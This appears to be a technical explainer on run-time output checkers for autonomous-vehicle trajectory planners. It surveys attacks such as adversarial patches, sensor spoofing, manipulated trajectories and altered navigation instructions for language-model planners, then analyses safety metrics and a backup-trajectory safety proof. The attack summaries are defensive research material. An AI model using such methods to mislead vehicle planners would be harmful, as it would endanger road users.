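# Output Moderation for Trajectory Planners under Adversarial Inputs

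## Trajectory planners, adversarial inputs and output moderation

An automated vehicle or mobile robot follows a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Software called the trajectory planner computes this list. In output moderation, a separate component, the checker, examines each proposed trajectory while the machine is running and accepts it, ranks it against alternatives, corrects it or replaces it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, uses the term "output moderation" for one kind of defence against adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a model produces a wrong or harmful output.

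Output moderation is appealing because the checker only has to recognise an unsafe trajectory, not the attack behind it. However, the methods that Li and colleagues list under this name come from research on ordinary traffic, where other drivers are hard to predict but nobody is trying to deceive the car. The checker also depends on information about the surroundings, which an attacker may have tampered with too.

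### One driving decision

A car in the right-hand lane of a motorway is closing on a slower lorry. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, while satellite positioning and inertial sensors locate the car on a map. Perception software turns the readings into a perceived scene, an estimate of the positions, sizes and speeds of surrounding objects that may be wrong. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2020) describes a highway planner that tracks four numbers for each surrounding vehicle: its position and speed along the road, and its position and speed across it.

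A trajectory predictor then forecasts where those vehicles will go. In that planner's simplest forecast, each vehicle keeps its current speed and lane unless part of its body is already in the next lane and it is still moving sideways into that lane. The trajectory planner uses the forecast to choose whether to overtake the lorry or stay behind it, and which path to take. Motion control converts the result into an acceleration and a steering angle. The cycle repeats a moment later with new readings.

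Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, group localisation, perception, prediction, planning and motion control into the third layer of a four-layer model. Sensors and actuators form the lowest layer, operating systems and communication software the second, and remote maps, fleet data and software updates the top. They stress that a failure seldom stays in the layer where it began. For instance, a false lidar return becomes an object in the perceived scene, then produces a forecast for a vehicle that does not exist, and finally causes hard braking on an empty road.

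An end-to-end planner merges several of these steps into one trained network, which takes in camera images, sometimes with a written instruction, and outputs a trajectory or even control commands. Li and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which take images and text as input, as covering the whole path from visual input to action. Such a network may contain something like perception and prediction, but it need not produce a list of surrounding vehicles that an engineer or another program could read.

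The checker sits between the planner and motion control. In a car with separate modules, it can use the same perceived scene and forecasts as the planner, which saves computing time but means that one false reading can cause errors in both. With an end-to-end planner, it needs its own perception software or an extra output from the network that reports where objects are. The checker's independence from the planner therefore depends on where it gets its scene data, not on its place in the chain.

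### What an attacker can alter

Sensors are noisy even when nobody interferes, and engineers allow for this. Brüdigam and colleagues model the error in a measured position or speed as random, centred on zero and within a known bounded set. An attacker can choose the error for its effect and need not stay inside that set. Feng and colleagues write that safety traditionally concerns random faults and unintended interactions, while security concerns deliberate attacks. They add that the consequences are often similar in a physical machine, since an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure.

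Sensor data are the most direct point of entry. An attacker can change pixel values inside the system or alter something the sensor observes, such as a road sign. Li and colleagues describe patches, which are patterns computed to conceal objects from a detector. An attack called Tracker Hijacking alters a few video frames to cause a lasting error in how other objects are tracked. Another, JackZebra, uses patches on the attacker's vehicle to steer a victim car to a destination the attacker chooses. Attackers can also spoof other sensors by feeding them false signals. Feng and colleagues cite lidar spoofing that impairs obstacle detection and GPS spoofing that corrupts the vehicle's estimate of its position. After such an attack, the planner may compute correctly but use wrong information about the scene.

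A trajectory predictor can make a wrong forecast even when the perceived scene is accurate. It extrapolates from the recent movements of other road users, so an attacker who controls a car can move it in a way that produces a bad forecast. *Adversarial attack on trajectory prediction* presents a method of this kind, Adv-GAN, which generates trajectories that imitate real driving. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other until one produces convincing imitations. "Adversarial" in this name refers to the training, not the attack. A vehicle model then adjusts the generated trajectories so that a car could drive them. The resulting trajectories caused considerable deviations in the predictions.

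Some of the methods that Li and colleagues list as attacks on trajectory planners are closer to stress tests. LC uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train simulated agents to cause collisions. STRIVE modifies real traffic scenes until they become difficult for the planner. These tests are relevant to output moderation because a planner can fail them even when the car perceives everything correctly, in which case an input filter has no false reading to detect.

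Attackers can also target the planner's maps and instructions. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Zheng and colleagues corrupted the maps that trajectory predictors use as context. Planners based on language models also take written instructions as input. In 2024, Wen and colleagues inserted and swapped text in navigation instructions, which significantly degraded planners based on GPT-3, GPT-4 and LLaMA. The errors were concentrated at intersections and other ambiguous places. A planner misled in this way may propose a smooth, collision-free path down the wrong street.

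Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and instead queries the model, builds a substitute for it or generates many candidate situations. Of the sixteen adversarial attacks on planners in the survey's table, ten are black-box.

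Both labels usually describe what the attacker knows about the planner or the predictor. They do not specify whether the attacker knows that a checker exists and how it works. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. Tests of a defence against only attackers unaware of it give little basis for predicting what an adaptive attack would do.

### Three places to defend

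A defender can change the model, screen its inputs or check its outputs. Robust training changes the model before deployment. For example, Thumm and colleagues replaced or adjusted a learning agent's actions during reinforcement learning so that the trained agent would trigger its failsafe less often and commit fewer safety violations. Such training can complement a run-time safeguard, since it aims to reduce how often the safeguard intervenes.

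Input moderation acts on data before the planner uses it. For camera images, *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes "detection and removal", in which software finds an adversarial patch and removes it from the image. For instructions, *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025) proposes Pinpoint, which classifies a command as safe or unsafe using the internal states of the language model processing it. Both methods have to detect the problem in the input itself.

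Feng and colleagues observe that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a hazardous action, because the hazard depends on the surroundings. Screening text does not establish whether the resulting motion respects the machine's physical limits or avoids nearby obstacles. They argue for checking proposed plans and actions against physical constraints, as well as checking meaning and context. Output moderation performs the physical check. It can catch a dangerous trajectory whether an attack, a software fault or bad luck produced it, as long as the danger is detectable from the information available to the checker.

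Suppose the planner in the motorway example proposes to pull out just ahead of a faster car in the left lane. If the gap is large enough, the checker accepts the proposal and motion control carries it out. If the gap is too small and the planner has supplied several candidates, the checker can re-rank them and move "stay behind the lorry" to the top, which helps only if one of the candidates is safe. The checker can also correct the proposal, perhaps by delaying the lane change until the other car has passed, but then it must do some planning itself. Or it can replace the proposal with a backup trajectory, such as braking within the lane, that it has already verified as safe under stated assumptions.

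A checker that can reject a proposed trajectory also needs a replacement for it. A chatbot filter can just withhold an answer, but a car travelling at motorway speed keeps moving when it receives no new trajectory.

### The older idea behind the checker

Control engineers used this arrangement long before anyone applied it to learned planners. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine under normal conditions. A decision module switches to a much simpler, verified controller before the machine leaves the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover. The safety argument therefore depends on the simple controller and the switch. Run-time assurance is a broader name for supervising an unverified component during operation. A safety filter is similar, but it usually adjusts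 a command instead of switching controllers. It searches for the smallest change that keeps the machine within a safe set of states.

The version for road driving is fail-safe trajectory planning. One earlier method, which Brüdigam and colleagues cite among their inspirations, first plans the best trajectory for the most likely behaviour of surrounding traffic. It then adds an emergency trajectory to a standstill, starting at the last point from which the car is still guaranteed to avoid a collision. The car can therefore follow a plan that assumes likely behaviour from other drivers for as long as a safe stop is still guaranteed.

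The basic Simplex scheme protects against a faulty controller but assumes that the machine's measured state is correct. If the decision module receives a false position or speed, it may switch controllers too late or not at all. A defence against adversarial inputs cannot make that assumption, so a safety proof that allows for a faulty planner does not necessarily hold when a sensor is spoofed.

### The three works in the survey

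In their survey, Li and colleagues divide adversarial defences for trajectory planning into robust training and robust inference, which means protection at run time. Of the five defences in their table, two belong to robust training and three are labelled "output moderation". That label is the survey's own interpretation of these three works, whose stated purposes are different.

The planner of Brüdigam and colleagues comes closest to the description. It combines stochastic model predictive control, which plans over a short horizon while allowing a small probability of breaking a safety constraint, with a backup trajectory that can replace the planner's choice. It is designed for efficient driving among vehicles whose movements are uncertain. Its safety guarantee assumes that those vehicles obey the traffic rules built into the forecast, and the paper states that no prediction can reliably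 account for vehicles that break them. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who is willing to drive illegally, even if the attacker tampers with nothing.

The lane-change classifier fits the label less well. *Risky Action Recognition in Lane Change Video Clips using Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Yurtsever, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to sort camera recordings of human drivers' lane changes into safe and risky ones. Li and colleagues write that planners can use its results to filter out or down-weight risky manoeuvres. That use is possible, but the 2019 experiments include no planner, proposed trajectory or attacker. The network also classifies a lane change from video of it happening, whereas a checker has to assess the manoeuvre before the car makes it.

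The remaining entry, CSP-GAN-LSTM, forecasts the movements of surrounding vehicles and estimates the risk of a collision. Its purpose is reasonable decision-making in highway driving, according to the abstract of *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction based Predictive Collision Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023). The abstract expands "GAN" as "graph attention network", not "generative adversarial network". A graph attention network weighs the influence of neighbouring vehicles on one another.

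Only the first of the three contains a complete mechanism for overruling a planner. The other two produce risk estimates that a checker could use, but someone would first have to apply them to the planner's own proposals and decide how much risk is too much.

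## Tests for an unsafe trajectory

The threshold for unacceptable risk depends on how the checker measures risk. It can estimate the time left before a collision, the probability of a collision, the gap needed if the car ahead brakes hard, or every position another vehicle could reach. The same trajectory can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 metres behind another travelling at 25 m/s, and its planner proposes to hold its speed for the next planning step.

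### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users hit each other if both move as a simple motion model predicts. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure of its kind. For one car following another at constant speed, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so the checker needs only the gap and the two speeds. Here TTC is 40 / (30 − 25) = 8 seconds, so the proposal easily passes a threshold of a few seconds.

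*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines TTC more generally as the earliest future time at which the predicted distance between two road users falls to zero. If it never does, TTC is infinite. The result depends on the motion model, which usually assumes that both road users keep their current speed. If the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does nothing, the gap closes in 2.6 seconds instead of 8. If both cars keep travelling at 25 m/s, TTC is infinite even when they are five metres apart.

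TTC works less well at junctions. A model that treats vehicles as points predicts a collision only if both reach the same point at the same moment. This rarely happens, so TTC is often infinite even when two paths cross. Westhofen and colleagues describe several remedies, such as giving vehicles a realistic size or predicting several trajectories for each. Another measure, predictive encroachment time, compares when the two vehicles are predicted to reach the crossing point. A small difference between these times signals danger even if the model predicts a near miss.

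Whether a given time is long enough also depends on what the car can do. The brake threat number divides the deceleration needed to avoid a collision by the deceleration available. At 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. In the example, the follower needs to slow at only about 0.3 m/s² if the car ahead keeps its speed. With 6 m/s² of braking available, the brake threat number is about 0.05. Like the TTC, this number assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, even though it looks more reassuring.

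*Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (Han, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares time to collision (TTC) with a method that uses forecasts. The planner draws several candidate paths, divides each into slices, and compares each slice with a map of the risk predicted for when the car would be there. The riskiest slice limits the speed for the whole path, and the planner picks the path that allows the highest speed. In hazardous scenarios the team designed, the risk map was 95.83% accurate and TTC was 62.5% accurate. The paper does not define accuracy or give the number of scenarios, and both percentages are possible with as few as 24. The comparison supports using forecasts, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

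### Probability of collision

A checker can replace the single forecast with a range of possible movements and calculate the probability of a collision. It then accepts a trajectory only if that probability stays below a limit, a rule called a chance constraint. This requires more data than TTC does, because the checker needs the uncertainty of each measurement and forecast as well as the most likely value.

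In the planner of Brüdigam and colleagues, the chance constraint sets a minimum probability that the car stays within a safe region at each step of the forecast. They tried values from 0.8 to 0.999. The planner draws a rectangle around each vehicle's predicted position and enlarges it to allow for errors, which it assumes are normally distributed. The added margin is about 1.8 standard deviations of the position error at a required probability of 0.8, and about 3.7 at 0.999. The planner can then enforce the probability by checking a distance, which is quick to compute. If other drivers do not behave as the distribution assumes, the margin no longer corresponds to the stated probability.

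Even with the right distribution, a chance constraint does not guarantee safety. Suppose it allows a 1% risk of violation at each step, and the car takes that full risk for 100 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Brüdigam and colleagues use steps of 0.2 seconds, so 100 steps take only 20 seconds.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. If the car has misjudged another vehicle's speed, or the other driver has decided to change lanes, the forecast will probably be wrong for many steps in a row. Violations then come in clusters, and the probability of at least one is lower than if the steps were independent. A 1% risk at every step can mean a total risk over 100 steps anywhere from 1%, if a run with one violation has a violation at every step, to 100%, if no two violations ever occur in the same run.

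Engineers often estimate the risk of a whole trajectory by checking a series of points along it. They either add up the risks at those points, which treats collisions at different points as mutually exclusive, or multiply the probabilities of avoiding a collision at each point, which treats collisions as independent. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that, in a standard setting with normally distributed errors, adding more points along a fixed path makes the sum grow without limit and the risk estimate from multiplication approach 100%, whatever the true risk. A checker could therefore reject a harmless trajectory just because an engineer chose a finer time step.

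The estimates can also be too low. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that the estimates ignore collisions between the chosen points. Fast formulas for the risk at a single point also add errors. Some treat obstacles as points or use the probability at one position to represent the robot's whole volume, and *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023) reports that these methods usually have large errors. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) warns that some approximations underestimate the collision probability and so let unsafe plans through.

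Monte Carlo simulation avoids much of this by running the trajectory many times with random errors and counting the collisions. It handles dependence between steps directly, but it takes time. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) found simple Monte Carlo too slow for real-time planning with seven degrees of freedom. Its planner instead adds up the risks at separate points, then redistributes the allowed risk among them to make the result less cautious. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) proposes saving time by choosing the random samples more carefully.

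A car can violate the constraint without colliding. The rectangle in Brüdigam and colleagues' planner is larger than the vehicle, and its length includes a braking distance that depends on both cars' speeds. A car that enters the rectangle loses some of that margin. The planner also recalculates the trajectory at every step, so it can often correct a violation predicted two seconds ahead. The 63% in the example is therefore the chance of entering the margin at least once, and the chance of a crash could be far lower.

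Even so, the team's emergency simulation shows how a chance constraint can fail. A car in the left lane braked hard, and the car behind it began to swerve into the centre lane. The automated car, running without its backup trajectory, moved towards the centre lane too, because the predicted probability of a collision was still below the limit. Then the slower car in the right lane slowed further and blocked the way back. The planner could no longer find any trajectory that met the constraint, and the car crashed.

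### Worst-case safe distance

A checker can assume that the car ahead will brake hard, rather than estimate how likely that is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes this approach. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to formalise the legal duty of reasonable care on the road. Under RSS, a following distance is safe if the two cars would not touch when the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows and the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time, then brakes at a set minimum rate until it stops.

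The minimum distance D is:

D = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the reaction time. The car behind accelerates at up to a during the reaction time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car ahead travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

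In the example, suppose the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The required distance is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 39.1, or about 56.3 metres. The gap is 40 metres, so the checker rejects the plan even though its TTC is a comfortable 8 seconds. In this worst case, the follower would hit the stopped car at about 14 m/s, 3.3 seconds after the car ahead began to brake.

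Other assumptions about the follower change the verdict, as these calculations with the same speeds, reaction time and braking ahead show.

| Follower's braking | Acceleration during reaction time | Required distance | Verdict on a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 56.3 m | Fail |
| 6 m/s² | none | 50.9 m | Fail |
| 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 36.3 m | Pass |
| 8 m/s² | none | 32.2 m | Pass |

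Braking matters more here than acceleration. If the follower might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it reacts, it must be able to brake at about 7.5 m/s² for a 40-metre gap to be enough. A checker therefore needs the gap, both speeds and a realistic figure for how hard the car can brake on the current road surface. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof that the follower brakes less sharply than the car ahead. Brüdigam and colleagues assume that their automated car can brake at least as hard as the vehicles around it, and they set the reaction time to zero when sizing their safety rectangle. With no reaction time and 8 m/s² of braking for both cars, the RSS formula would require a gap of only 17.2 metres.

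RSS also assumes that the car ahead will not reverse or brake harder than the chosen maximum. A very high maximum would cover more cases but make the follower extremely cautious. In the limit, the follower must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would raise the required distance in the first row of the table to about 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say such a rule would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

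An RSS failure means that the situation has become dangerous, but not necessarily that a crash will follow. The follower must begin its "proper response", which in this case is to brake at the set minimum rate or harder once the reaction time is over, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a computer theorem prover to prove that no collisions occur in the forward direction. It also derived monitors from the formal model to check whether simulated cars comply with it.

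The same method extends to other vehicles. For oncoming traffic, the required distance includes the stopping distances of both cars. When several vehicles are nearby, the checker can calculate a separate acceleration limit for each and apply the strictest, which keeps the computation manageable. RSS is meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident, but it does not guarantee that the car will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which can do nothing to stop one of them from driving into it.

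### Reachable sets

A reachable set accounts for many possible actions, while the formula for a safe following distance considers only hard braking. The set contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a given time under assumed limits on its motion. The checker calculates this set for each nearby vehicle at each moment of the planned trajectory, and rejects the trajectory if the car would be inside any of the sets at the corresponding moment.

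Brüdigam and colleagues assume that other vehicles can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and brake at up to 9 m/s². After two seconds, the car ahead in the example could therefore be anywhere from 32 to 60 metres beyond its present position, a range of 28 metres, compared with 7 metres after one second. The planner enlarges this set of possible positions to allow for sensor error, sideways movement and the size of both vehicles. It also joins the sets for successive moments so that it doesn't miss a collision between those moments.

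Physical limits alone would make the sets too large for useful driving, so the planner narrows them by assuming that other vehicles follow certain traffic rules. Its guarantee depends on these assumptions. Other vehicles are assumed to stay on the road, not reverse and avoid hitting the vehicle directly ahead. They are also assumed to change lanes at most once within the forecast, and only if they have enough speed and room. The checker also needs the position, speed and lane of every nearby vehicle, the road layout and a limit on sensor error. A falsified gap would put the set in the wrong place, just as it would give the wrong TTC or safe distance.

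### Safe now and safe afterwards

Suppose the follower in the example holds its speed for two seconds. Ignoring the extra margins, it remains 12 metres short of the nearest point the car ahead could have reached, so the trajectory avoids the reachable set throughout. But in the worst case, the car ahead is travelling at only 7 m/s by then, while the follower is still travelling at 30 m/s. The follower can no longer avoid a collision by braking, even though the trajectory passed at every moment the checker examined.

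A trajectory can be free of collisions and still leave the car unable to avoid one afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a broken-down lorry 100 metres ahead, and its planner proposes to hold that speed for three seconds. The car covers 90 metres without hitting anything, but it then has 10 metres left and needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Unless it can steer around the lorry, it has to start braking about 1.5 seconds into the trajectory. Westhofen and colleagues call this last opportunity the time to manoeuvre, or the time to brake when the manoeuvre is braking.

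A trajectory can therefore be free of collisions and still leave the car no safe way to continue. A TTC threshold of three seconds would accept the start of this plan, because the lorry is 3.3 seconds away. A chance constraint that covers only the planned three seconds would accept all of it. RSS's safe distance includes room to stop, but the checker has to apply it along the whole trajectory or repeat the check as the car moves. If the car takes half a second to react and does not accelerate during that time, the required distance to the lorry is about 71 metres. The plan passes at the start and fails after about one second, when the car has just enough time left to react and stop.

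Reachable sets need an extra condition at the end of the trajectory. Brüdigam and colleagues require the car to finish aligned with the road, at a speed and distance from which full braking would avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. With this condition, they can use reachable sets to build a backup trajectory that stays safe after the forecast ends.

### Drivability and traffic rules

A trajectory that avoids other vehicles can still be impossible to drive. If the tyres cannot grip well enough for a proposed turn, the car will follow a different path from the one the checker approved. Brüdigam and colleagues therefore limit acceleration and steering, as well as how quickly each can change. Their car must also stay on the road and below a maximum speed. Braking and turning share the same tyre grip, so a car may be unable to do both at once as planned, even if it could do either alone. Checking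 this requires an estimate of the friction between the tyres and the road.

Traffic-rule tests compare the trajectory with speed limits, lane markings and rights of way. They can reject manoeuvres that a collision test would accept, such as driving on the wrong side of an empty road. The two tests can also conflict when an object suddenly appears in front of the car. In that case, Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives avoiding the crash priority over rules about lane lines and shoulders, provided the car does not cause another crash. A checker that rejected every trajectory across a solid line could block the only safe trajectory.

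## Model predictive control with a backup trajectory

The planner of Brüdigam and colleagues solves two optimisation problems every 0.2 seconds. It solves a stochastic problem to find an efficient trajectory, with a chance constraint that allows a small risk, and a backup problem to find a trajectory that avoids the other vehicles' reachable sets. The car follows the start of the efficient trajectory only if a backup still exists afterwards, so the backup search acts as the checker.

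### The efficient trajectory

As is usual in model predictive control (MPC), the planner applies only the first action of each plan, then plans again from new measurements. The horizon is ten steps, or two seconds. For each step the planner chooses an acceleration a and a steering angle δ, and a model predicts where they would take the car.

The model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it ignores tyre slip. It tracks the distance s along the road, the sideways offset d from the centre of the right-hand lane, the heading φ relative to the road and the speed v:

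ds/dt = v cos(φ + α), dd/dt = v sin(φ + α), dφ/dt = (v / l) sin α, dv/dt = a

Here l is the distance from the centre of gravity to the rear axle. The steering angle determines α, the angle between the car's axis and its direction of travel. At every step the planner replaces these equations with a linear approximation around the car's current state. The approximation makes the optimisation quicker to solve but is less accurate when the car steers sharply.

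The planner looks for the inputs with the lowest cost. With the weights and the target speed of 27 m/s (97 km/h) that the team used, the cost is:

J = Σ [10(v − 27)² + 0.25(d − d*)² + 0.2φ² + 0.33a² + 5δ² + 0.33(Δa)² + 15(Δδ)²]

The sum runs over the ten steps, d* is the centre of the current lane, and Δ marks a change from one step to the next. Following a lorry at 20 m/s adds 490 per step to the sum, while driving a whole lane width away from d* adds about 3, so the optimisation strongly favours overtaking.

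The planner also needs to know how wrong its forecasts of other vehicles could be. It assumes that each driver steers back towards a lane centre and a steady speed, with random accelerations on top, and that the first measurement has a random error too. Let Σₖ be the covariance of the forecast error after k steps, which describes how far the forecast position and speed may be off. Then:

Σₖ₊₁ = BWBᵀ + (A + BK) Σₖ (A + BK)ᵀ

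The term with W, the covariance of the random accelerations, adds new uncertainty about the driver. The rest carries the existing error forward. A and B describe how the vehicle moves, and K describes how strongly the driver corrects deviations.

With the paper's values, the standard deviation of the position error along the road grows from 0.5 metres at the start to about 0.85 metres after two seconds. At a required probability of 0.8, this adds about 1.5 metres to the length of the safety rectangle around the vehicle. A reachable set is 28 metres long after two seconds, before the planner adds any margins. The stochastic problem can therefore allow overtaking in traffic where a worst-case planner would stay behind.

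At each step, the planner sets a straight line for each nearby rectangle, which the car must not cross. For a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, the line slopes so that the car can move left and pass. For a vehicle in a lane to the right, the line runs along the road. The stochastic problem omits vehicles close behind in the same lane, on the assumption that they will keep their distance. Its solution is a list of ten pairs, each with an acceleration and a steering angle, and only the first pair becomes the proposal.

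### The search for a backup

The backup search starts from the state the car would be in after carrying out the proposal. At 27 m/s, that is 5.4 metres further along the road. The search uses the same car model and cost function, but replaces the chance constraints with reachable sets. It also accounts for vehicles behind the car, which may change lanes to pass it. It does not plan to overtake, because the line behind a slower vehicle now runs straight across the road.

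To the end of the backup, where the car is aligned with the road and has room to brake, the planner adds full braking with the wheels straight until the car stops. This takes another three seconds from 27 m/s. It stores the whole sequence and repeats the following procedure every 0.2 seconds:

1. Measure the states of the car and the surrounding vehicles. Keep the backup stored at the previous step.
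2. Solve the stochastic problem. If it has a solution, take the first input as the proposal and predict the state it would lead to. If it has no solution, go to step 4.
3. Search for a backup from the predicted state. If one exists, apply the proposal, store the new backup with its final braking, and go to step 6. Otherwise, go to step 5.
4. Search for a backup from the current state. If one exists, apply its first input, store the remaining inputs with the final braking, and go to step 6. Otherwise, go to step 5.
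5. Apply the first input of the stored backup and keep the rest.
6. Start again at the next time step.

If both problems fail, the car still has an input to apply. The car commits to only 0.2 seconds of the efficient trajectory at a time, so the checker does not need to approve the rest. The later part may pass through a reachable set, because by the time the car gets there, the planner will have calculated a new trajectory and checked its first input.

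In the middle of a lane change, the car needs a backup horizon long enough to finish the manoeuvre or return to its lane. If the horizon is too short, no backup exists for the start of a lane change, and the car abandons the manoeuvre. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) presents a more general version of the method, in which a backup controller has to find a safe trajectory after each stochastic input.

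### What the safety argument assumes

The safety argument has five premises:

1. The planner knows the current state. Measurements of other vehicles may be wrong by at most 0.25 metres along the road and about 3 centimetres across it. An attacker who falsifies the perceived scene can break this premise without touching the planner.
2. Other vehicles stay within the assumed motion limits and obey the assumed traffic rules. The simulations limit sideways acceleration to 0.4 m/s², so a vehicle driving straight ahead can move only 0.8 metres sideways in two seconds. A driver who swerves harder breaks the premise.
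3. The car can carry out the backup. Its motion must match the model, and it must be able to brake at least as hard as the vehicles around it. Braking at 9 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.9, which a dry road may provide but a wet one usually does not.
4. The computation ends in time. If the backup search runs late, the algorithm treats it as having no solution and uses the stored backup. A slow solver therefore makes the car less efficient but not less safe, as long as the car still applies the stored input on time. In the simulations, the average solving times for the two problems added up to more than 0.2 seconds.
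5. A safe backup exists at the start. Someone who switches the system on in the middle of an emergency gets no guarantee.

The paper assumes that both the nonlinear equations and their linear approximation match the real car. This is an idealisation, because the two give different results when the car steers. A margin for model error would make the assumption more realistic, but it would also lead to more rejected proposals.

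Given the premises, the proof works by induction. The claim is that at every step, the car has a stored sequence of inputs that keeps it safe from its current state until it stops. At the start, this is true by assumption. Suppose it is true at step h. There are then three possibilities:

- The car applies the proposal because the planner has found a backup from the resulting state. The new backup is safe from there.
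- The stochastic problem fails, but the planner finds a backup from the current state. The car applies its first input, and the rest of the backup is safe from the state it reaches.
- The planner finds no new backup. The car applies the first input of the old one, and the rest remains safe.

In all three cases, the claim is also true at step h + 1, and so at every later step. The old backup remains valid because it avoids every place the other vehicles could reach under the assumed limits, including wherever they have actually gone. It also does not run out, because it ends with the car stopped, and the car can stay stopped.

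Recursive feasibility means that if a safe solution exists now, one will exist at every later step. This property applies to the combined algorithm, including its stored backup, but either optimisation problem may still have no solution at a particular step.

The planner checks only the first two seconds of the backup trajectory against reachable sets. During the final braking that follows, safety depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead and on other drivers obeying the rules, for example by not cutting into a gap that is too small. The paper also counts a standstill as safe, which assumes that drivers behind will avoid the stopped car.

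### Motorway simulations

Brüdigam and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated three-lane motorway with five other vehicles. The automated car starts in the right-hand lane, 70 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. Another vehicle at 20 m/s is further ahead in the centre lane. In the left lane, one vehicle travelling at 32 m/s is ahead of the automated car and another is behind it. The fifth vehicle is far behind in the right-hand lane.

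In the regular scenario, all five keep their speeds and lanes. The emergency scenario is the sequence of hard braking and swerving in which the car crashed without its backup trajectory. The team compared the combined planner with the stochastic planner alone and with the backup planner alone, and measured performance over each run with the cost function.

| Planner | Regular scenario | Emergency scenario |
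|---|---|---|
| Stochastic planner alone | Cost 11.32, overtakes | Collision |
| Backup planner alone | Cost 40,300, never overtakes | Cost 42,800, no collision, never overtakes |
| Combined planner | Cost 11.32, overtakes | Cost 33,400, no collision, overtakes later |

The large difference in cost in the regular scenario comes mainly from the heavy weight on speed. Driving at 20 m/s instead of 27 m/s for about 16 seconds would produce a cost of 40,300. The combined planner was no slower than the stochastic planner because it never had to intervene. Raising the required probability from 0.8 to 0.999 barely changed the cost, which stayed between 11.2 and 11.6.

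In the emergency scenario, the combined planner began to overtake, but at step 27 the stochastic problem had no solution. The backup planner took over for five steps, or one second, and the car slowed and returned to the right-hand lane. At step 37, the stochastic planner proposed overtaking again, but the vehicle that had swerved was still too close, and the proposed input would have left the car without a backup trajectory. The car applied its stored backup instead and overtook once there was enough room.

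The combined planner's cost function value was 22% lower than the backup planner's in this scenario. The team chose the scenario because it made the stochastic planner crash, so the result shows that the backup can prevent a crash but not how often a car would need it. They also ran 1,000 simulations of 25 seconds each with random starting positions and speeds, and saw no collisions. However, the other vehicles kept constant speeds and stayed in their lanes, so these roughly seven hours of simulated overtaking reveal little about emergencies.

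None of the simulations included an adversarial input. The planner allowed for bounded sensor noise, and even the vehicle making the emergency stop braked no harder than the limit used to compute the reachable sets. The tests therefore cover unexpected driving within the proof's assumptions, but not false information about the scene.

### Supervising a learned planner

The system moderates its own stochastic planner. The induction uses only the stored backup and the check on the state the proposal leads to, so it holds however the proposal was calculated. In principle, a neural network could supply the proposal instead.

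Many learned planners output waypoints, which are future positions for the car, rather than accelerations and steering angles. A separate controller then steers and accelerates the car to follow them. To find a backup trajectory, the checker would first have to predict where that controller will take the car before the next check, including any tracking error.

How long the car commits to each output also affects where the backup must start. If the network updates every half second, a car travelling at 27 m/s would commit to 13.5 metres at a time. The backup would have to start from the end of that stretch, unless the checker examines shorter pieces and can interrupt the plan between updates.

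In the motorway emergency, the backup first took over because the stochastic problem had no solution. A neural network gives no such signal. It usually produces a trajectory even in a situation unlike any in its training data, so the backup check has to catch every unsafe proposal by itself.

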